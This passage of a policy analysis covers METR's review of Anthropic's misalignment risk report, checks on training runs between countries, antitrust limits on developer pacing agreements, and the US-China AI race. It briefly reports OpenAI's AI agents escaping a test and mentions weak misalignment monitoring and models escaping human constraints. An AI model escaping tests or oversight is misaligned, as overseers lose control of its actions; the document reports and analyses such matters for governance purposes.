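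On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

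If a model is safe because it can't yet do much damage, its successor may not be, and the review gives little reason to expect that safeguards will have improved enough by then to keep it safe. So the review's finding of low risk fits fairly well with Amodei's case for slowing down.

Working from a document, Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. They were much less able to check the evidence itself or look for problems that Anthropic hadn't noticed. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

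Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a veto right can still matter, because if a developer blocked a harsher review, the public might never learn it existed.

In its second investigation, published two weeks later, METR examined far more of Anthropic's evidence than in its first but could show the public much less of it. The deeper access did let METR question the company's judgment about its threshold for automated research. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future work to have different terms. It would help if those terms removed the veto and let evaluators choose their own questions.

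### Checks between countries

An agreement with China would need much of this to work between governments that distrust each other. Existing arrangements are much more limited. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it relies on each side to report truthfully and gives neither a way to check the other's reports.

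The most concrete proposals, including the draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence, start by tracking chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies manufacture. Arms control offers some precedent. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 on-site inspections a year to check each other's declared nuclear forces.

Counting works better for missiles than for chips, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a data center with 100,000 of them can do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. An inspector who visits every three months and finds all 100,000 chips in place knows how much training the country could do, but not whether it has done any.

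Small projects are harder to find than large ones. At the same speed, about 6,300 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in six months. With cooling, they might use around 9 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what the largest AI data centers need. Since Anthropic trained frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors probably couldn't detect a secret training run from power consumption alone and would have to rely more on tracing chips from the factory. A secret project would still need many more chips for experiments than for its final run. Kaplan emphasizes that compute may remain the most important resource in AI research, so limiting it could slow such a project even if inspectors never found the final run.

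Inspectors would need details of the computations to learn what declared chips have been doing. A developer could save copies of a model at several points during training, and inspectors could then rerun a short stretch with the declared code and data to see whether they get the next saved copy. This could confirm an honest account of a training run, but it would also reveal some of the developer's most valuable secrets to a foreign government. To limit this exposure, the two countries might use a sealed facility that both trusted, or chips with built-in monitoring. Nobody has shown that either would work at the scale of a frontier model against a government determined to evade the checks.

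Loss would be even harder to check across borders. The two countries would need a secret test set that neither had written alone, and a way to run each other's models on it without being able to copy them. They would also need to detect models that the other side had never declared.

American companies could try some of these methods without waiting for China. Microsoft has already reported a model's loss on OpenAI's test set, and Google, Meta and Anthropic could do the same on a test set that an outside body controls. That body could then check each developer's largest training runs against the developer's computing logs. These companies share a legal system and are much less suspicious of each other than the American and Chinese governments are, so checks that failed among the companies would be unlikely to work between the two countries.

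## Would an agreement to slow down break competition law?

Even if American developers could check each other's training runs, they might break the law by agreeing to limit those runs. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rivals from fixing prices. It also generally forbids them from agreeing to produce less or improve their products more slowly, because customers then pay more or wait longer for something better. Companies that make such an agreement may be acting as a cartel, and good motives are a weak defense.

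Antitrust law can therefore punish the cooperation that might end the race. In the two-company game, each company gets only 1 more from being careful together than from racing, so an expected legal cost above 1 would wipe out the gain.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

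- **Automatic (*per se*) illegality.** Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering the reasons for them, because they nearly always harm customers. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output are the usual examples.
- **The rule of reason.** Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own doesn't violate it. Sacks was right that Anthropic and OpenAI could each do this without permission. Public offers to slow down together carry more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, obtained an order against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how the company and its only rival could end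 a price war. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That offer has a similar form, but it concerns safety rather than prices.

Losing an antitrust case is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages. If four developers delayed their new models and a court found that this cost customers $300 million, the developers would owe $900 million, and the court could make any one of them pay all of it. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials choose not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court could deter a company even from an agreement that a judge would eventually uphold.

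### Why safety is a weak defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethical rule against competitive bidding. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheaper and more dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a court can't make an exception for an industry where competition seems dangerous. Even under the rule of reason, courts count only benefits to competition.

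The other important case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), involved about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes. In 1983 they refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay, and it soon did. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was automatically illegal, even though higher pay might have improved the defense poor people received.

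The lawyers argued that they were trying to influence the government. The Court replied that competitors may lobby together for a law, but may not jointly withhold their services until they get it. AI companies can therefore lobby together for mandatory pacing, but they would run a much greater legal risk if they jointly withheld their models until Congress acted.

Both cases involved groups protecting their members' pay, and a court might be more sympathetic to companies trying to prevent a catastrophe. Felstead accepts this possibility, since most victims of a catastrophe would have no dealings with the companies. But one antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

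Developers might do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court repeated that limits on output are ordinarily treated as automatically illegal. It weighed the effects of this limit anyway, because college sports can't exist without some agreed rules, and then struck it down. AI companies could similarly argue that customers won't trust powerful models without common standards. This is a fairly good argument for a shared test, but a strained one for a limit on how good the products can be.

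### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

**Sharing threat information** is the legally safest form of cooperation. A warning about a new way to trick models helps every company protect its customers, and it needn't reveal prices or launch plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI, but says it probably doesn't cover talks about release dates or the pace of development.

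Singh notes in ProMarket that even exchanging information can violate Section 1, whether or not anyone fixes a price. Her example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix security flaws. Google and the security company CrowdStrike took part, but smaller security companies didn't and could claim the group had shut them out.

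Companies seem to be more cautious than the law requires. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had discussed how to identify distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Its authors helped develop a bill to solve this problem, so they have some reason to emphasize it, but the testimony supports them.

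**Adopting a common safety test** also carries fairly little legal risk if each company decides for itself what to do about the results. The main risk is that the test keeps competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to vote against plastic conduit at a meeting on an influential fire safety code. Plastic conduit narrowly lost the vote, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a plastic manufacturer's antitrust victory. AI companies could reduce this risk by letting newcomers help write the test and take it at a reasonable price.

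Testing a rival's unreleased models carries more legal risk, because the results could reveal its progress and plans. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument in Lawfare that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models. Companies could avoid much of this risk by giving the results to an independent evaluator instead of to each other.

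If the companies also agreed not to release any model that failed the test, their agreement would limit output. That limit would be easier to justify than a general slowdown, because it would apply only after evidence of danger.

**A joint ceiling on training** is much riskier. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law, but the case shows that officials may challenge an agreement to improve a product more slowly. A ceiling could also stop other developers from overtaking the leaders. A ceiling that rose as developers met safety milestones would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

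The legal risk also depends on how the agreement is worded. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much safer legally, but it doesn't stop companies from racing.

**Delaying releases by a fixed period** is probably about as risky. A short delay would harm customers less than a ceiling that lasted for years. But a court might find it easier to condemn, because companies would be withholding finished products, a familiar kind of output restriction. A fixed delay would also apply to harmless models, which makes it harder to justify.

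Just Security describes a situation in which AI companies might each want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model, but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone. They could agree on a longer period, but would probably be too worried about antitrust law to try. It would be legally safer for the government to ask each company separately, provided the companies didn't also make promises to each other.

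Felstead considers a similar arrangement from *Coordinated Pausing*, in which each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must all pause. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court could treat the separate contracts as parts of one agreement.

He also points out a conflict between making a pause effective and making it legal. Firm commitments, notices to other companies, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to last, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

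### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, protects some joint research. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual damages. In the example of the four developers, that would reduce damages from $900 million to $300 million.

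A joint laboratory for alignment research could fit the act well, but a pause probably wouldn't, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. The act also suits formal ventures better than urgent cooperation. Just Security notes that researchers who find a danger may need to contact a rival quickly, without first negotiating a contract.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department intends to challenge a plan. This often takes months, but Singh notes that the department expedited these letters for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favorable letter makes a federal case less likely, but doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like these leave more room for joint safety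 work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of research and testing, but less so of limits on development.

### European law

European competition law applies to agreements that affect competition in the European Union, wherever the companies are based, so it can cover American developers. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development". An agreement among developers to cap training closely fits that description.

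Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. The companies have to prove all four. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or $2 billion for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

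A 2021 decision is a useful guide to how the European Commission might treat pacing. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had limited the size of the tanks that held the cleaning fluid, but hadn't fixed prices. The Commission also told them that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including talks about quality standards for the fluid.

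AI companies could make a similar distinction between common safety standards and limits on improvement. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may be possible if they don't prevent other companies from entering the market or growing. The carmakers' agreement left the air dirtier. Developers would say that theirs protected the public, but they would still have to meet the four conditions, and an American exemption wouldn't protect them in Europe.

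### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in a footnote to his September essay that some useful forms of pacing will need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions." OpenAI sounded less worried. Altman had already offered to start without a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks and didn't need one. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

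The two companies disagree less than it seems, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than slowing development, but Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress. Developers who jointly adopted the capability limits OpenAI proposed in November would face the same legal problem as under his plan.

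Competition officials were skeptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, and that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan said existing law covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety.

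Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. It proposes a structure for safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies also fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

The critics make a good case against an exemption for sharing warnings or designing tests, because the law mostly allows both already. They are less convincing about a joint slowdown. Kanter's argument depends on each company being able to be careful even if its rivals are not, which Amodei disputes. A company's lawyers also can't tell from general assurances about "legitimate" cooperation whether a ceiling on training would be legal.

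Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On September 17 he said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 7, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

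Nearly all of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

On July 23, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would create an exemption. They present it mainly as a defense against Chinese distillation. Their summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

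The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make such harms likely. It would let companies share information and help each other to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

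Companies relying on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their "exclusive purpose". Other purposes could play only an insubstantial part. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The bill would help with all four agreements, but its protection may be too uncertain for companies to rely on. If a joint delay saved each developer $500 million in training costs, a plaintiff could argue that saving money was also a substantial purpose of the delay. The bill also gives the public little protection from abuse. Companies have to notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, the notice is confidential, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. Requiring companies to publish a redacted notice and renew the agreement every few months would make abuse easier to spot.

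The bill has support from both parties in the House, including from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google and the Future of Life Institute among the bill's endorsers.

An antitrust exemption's best chance may be the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. But lawmakers were still negotiating the final version on December 1, according to Lau and colleagues, so the exemption isn't certain to be in it. The separate Banks-Schiff bill will expire in early January if Congress doesn't pass it.

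### What would settle the question

Agency guidance could come fastest. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering an update to the 2014 statement on cybersecurity. In February, the Justice Department and the FTC had also asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, to replace the general ones they withdrew in late 2024. Guidance could tell companies which safety tests and exchanges of information are acceptable. But the agencies can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. For cybersecurity, Congress passed a law giving companies firmer protection 20 months after the 2014 statement.

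A court ruling would carry more weight, but companies would first have to make an agreement and wait for someone to sue. The case could take years, and the ruling might depend on details that the next agreement didn't share.

A statute would be the most secure solution, and Congress could either permit a slowdown or require one. Felstead prefers a law that obliges developers to stop when they cross specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey such a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which an exemption like the one in the Banks-Schiff bill can't do. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

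Without waiting for Congress, companies could draft a specific pacing agreement, with a capability limit, an end date and an independent evaluator, and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before signing it. They would still risk private lawsuits and European enforcement if the answer were favorable, and a refusal would be strong evidence that they need a statute.

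## Would restraint hand the lead to China?

No American law can make Chinese developers slow down. In the two-company game, a penalty that applied to only one company made that company slow down while its rival raced ahead. Opponents of a slowdown expect the same to happen between the United States and China.

### The argument for staying ahead

In September, Trump dismissed Amodei's call for pacing. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins," according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter," in a quote reported by The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

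The argument behind these remarks is serious. A country with much better AI could break into its rivals' computer systems, develop weapons faster and outgrow them economically. Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the Senate that China's leaders know where they are behind and are mobilizing vast national resources to catch up. They have no obvious reason to stop just because American companies have. An American slowdown would then make an authoritarian government more likely to build dangerous AI first, without preventing anyone from building it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

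The prospect of recursive self-improvement makes Amodei want to slow down, but it also strengthens the argument against restraint. If AI starts building better AI with little human help, a country that gets there six months early might pull further ahead every month, which would make coming second a bigger disadvantage.

Amodei accepts much of this. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without creating a significant national security risk. He and Sacks therefore disagree less about China than about how much of that lead the United States can give up for safety.

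"Winning" is also vaguer than Trump makes it sound. A country that builds a superintelligence it can't control hasn't won, and the best model may not bring the most power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models that lag by a year or two and concentrates on putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Chinese open models are already popular abroad. Kumari notes that they made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, more than American models did. If applications matter most, a few months' delay at the frontier hurts the United States less than Sacks suggests, but a lead there also gives it less protection.

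### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap are close to Sacks's. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold back their best ones for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

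The gap in computing power is much wider. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites can't establish the national totals, especially as Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but the result is consistent with a wide gap.

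The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The actual lead is only about half as long, or two doublings, so Chinese developers are doing as well as if they had four times as much computing power.

The institute's explanation is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Beijing calls the accusations baseless and describes distillation as standard industry practice, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026). The technique is common, though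 Anthropic and OpenAI place restrictions on using it to build competing models.

The effect of pacing depends on how much distillation helps. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Institute for Progress based its figure partly on experiments with a single DeepSeek model, so the figure could be far off. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is larger, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply and use ideas that others have already tested.

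### What a delay would cost

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a delay is to subtract it from the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is 23 percent of a six-month lead, or about 12 percent of a 12-month one. The 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would use up half of a six-month lead, or a quarter of a 12-month one.

One such delay would not erase the lead, but repeated delays might. If American developers release two generations of models a year and lose 90 days on each, they fall about six months further behind their old schedule every year. A six-month lead would be gone within a year and a 12-month lead within two. If they instead lost six weeks once a year, a six-month lead would last more than four years.

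These calculations assume that each day of waiting is a day of lost progress, which is probably too pessimistic. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The calculations also assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed. If half of their position comes from following American developers, an American slowdown would leave them less to follow.

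The table compares two extremes. The middle column assumes that an American delay doesn't slow China at all. The last column assumes that China can use American models to stay 6.5 months behind the frontier, but that on its own it would be 13 months behind where the United States would have been without any delay.

| Total American delay | US lead if China doesn't slow at all | US lead if China depends on following |
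|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 months | China leads by 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 months | 1 month |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. Chinese developers have talented researchers and would not stop when they ran out of American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that under limits on computing power or automated research, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Mowshowitz is more confident, because he doubts that a country good at catching up would push the frontier much further once it got there. Neither view helps much if a slowdown must last many years, because a delay of 13 months or more eliminates the lead in both columns.

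The effect on the American lead also depends on what developers delay. If they keep building new models but wait longer to release them, Chinese developers lose fresh models to learn from, and the real gap might even widen, according to ChinaTalk. But capabilities inside American companies would grow as fast as before, so this gains little of the time that Amodei wants for alignment. His waiting period could instead help Chinese developers catch up, because it stops a developer from using a new model for research but doesn't by itself stop the developer from selling it. A Chinese company could train on the model's answers while the developer was still waiting. Developers could avoid this by delaying the release as well.

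### Export controls and a modest slowdown

Amodei proposes slowing down a little while making it harder for China to catch up. In his November essay, he wrote that this could give the United States "the best of both worlds," according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He wants to block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using data centers remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation. He asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which he said would strengthen the controls. In September, he predicted that such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

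Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that, largely because of these export controls, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

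But the controls leave large gaps. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have relabeled banned chips with a made-up brand name. The biggest gap is renting. The rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in data centers abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers there and fly home with it.

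Better enforcement can close some of these gaps. After the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

If a few months are decisive, chip sales matter at least as much as safety rules. The institute estimates that letting China double its computing power would shorten the US lead by a little over three months, about as much as a 90-day delay would. Yet Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in government. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company benefits from selling to China, argues that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But Beijing doesn't seem to want that dependence. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, the Chinese government told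 its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry.

The weaknesses of the controls don't count much against Amodei's plan, because he wants to fix them. Timing is a more serious problem. China keeps the chips it already has, so new controls take effect slowly, but a slowdown would start reducing the lead immediately.

### Do the controls make cooperation harder?

Amodei also wants agreements with China, and export controls may make China less willing to sign them. Peter Salib argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. His *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) proposes that the United States instead threaten to throttle trade to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat works only if China believes the restrictions would ease once it agreed. Controls that Washington means to keep whatever China does can gain time,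 but they give China no incentive to make a deal.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a more favorable view of the controls. They want the United States to extend its lead, partly because a bigger lead would give it more leverage in negotiations. This is plausible if China sees that it can't win the race. But if China concludes that any agreement would lock in its disadvantage, a bigger lead could make it try harder to catch up.

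Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have built a mathematical model of a two-country race, The New Indian Express reports. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leading country pauses and the other sprints to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply falls.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country values getting to superintelligence first at 100 and a catastrophe at −300, and thinks that getting there carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 300, or 40, so it races. If export controls halve its chance of getting there at all, racing is worth 20, and it still races. But if it comes to value a catastrophe at −600, racing is worth −5 and it would rather stop.

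The example leaves out what the chips cost, and a country with no realistic chance of success might give up. Amodei doesn't expect controls to change China's mind. He wants them to gain time, which they can do even if China keeps racing. Still, judging by the model, evidence about the dangers may do more to bring about an agreement than another round of controls. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay had three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

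### What China has said

The state-backed newspaper Global Times called that essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's AI development and preserving American dominance, in an editorial quoted by NDTV. It also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Global Times is more combative than China's diplomats usually are, but Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* also reports a Chinese worry that pacing could be a way to hamper Chinese developers. This reading is not unreasonable, since Amodei proposed a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

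Chinese officials have expressed more concern about the technology itself. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement doesn't show that the law will slow anyone down, because the standards could address what chatbots may tell users rather than how developers control a model in training.

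Later that month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

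A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten argued that the Chinese didn't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, because otherwise they wouldn't be so relaxed about trailing the United States by a year or two. The Qiushi essay is some evidence that this is changing. In terms of the race model, it suggests at least some people in the party now think a catastrophe would do China great harm. But the essay isn't a policy, and a government that takes superintelligence more seriously may also want it more.

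### What governments have agreed

The most direct agreement so far came from Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, promised another exchange by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

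Bessent had proposed the channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days earlier. One country could use it to warn the other about a rogue AI system, or to explain that something an autonomous system had done was not an attack. For example, American AI agents might escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese power company. Without a quick explanation, China might reasonably assume that the American government had ordered the break-in.

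VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the hotline agreement, but that neither government has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it. Trump said he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and most of that on his decision to rename it "super intelligence". He also ruled out sharing American advances with China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The hotline does not limit what either country does with AI, so it is best seen as a way to make accidents less dangerous.

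Two other efforts involve more countries but bind them even less. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, but the call does nothing to reassure either leading country about the other.

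On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Unlike the Paris Call, the proposal has a deadline, and both the United States and China belong to the United Nations. But Guterres can't make them agree, and either country could veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

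### Which agreements would be easier

Amodei thinks an agreement with China would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that neither side could gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. The table applies that test to the main proposals, ordered roughly by how difficult he thinks they are.

| Agreement | What a country could gain by cheating | Position in early December 2026 |
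|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow dangerous uses, such as AI help with biological weapons | Little | No joint rule specific to AI |
| Report serious incidents | Little, apart from avoiding embarrassment | Channel agreed, details undefined |
| Test models for acute dangers before release | Some time, by releasing models sooner | A dialogue, but no common tests |
| Limit recursive self-improvement | Possibly a decisive lead | No agreement |
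| Limit the overall pace, or halt | Possibly a decisive lead | No agreement |

**Biological weapons.** A good first step would be for both countries to require companies that make DNA to order to check each order for dangerous sequences. Even if AI makes pathogens easier to design, someone still has to turn the design into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China has about 34 percent of the world's providers, so if only the United States had rules, buyers could order elsewhere. The cost would fall mainly on DNA companies, so it would be hard for either side to see the rule as a trick to win the AI race. But the United States could hardly complain about Chinese delay, because the Trump administration dropped the previous American screening rules in 2025 and hasn't yet delivered the stronger ones it promised.

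**Limits on self-improvement** are much harder, because neither country can easily see whether the other is complying. The New Indian Express compares them with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. A data center training a successor model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. The methods that could tell them apart, such as rerunning part of a training run, remain unproven between governments that distrust each other.

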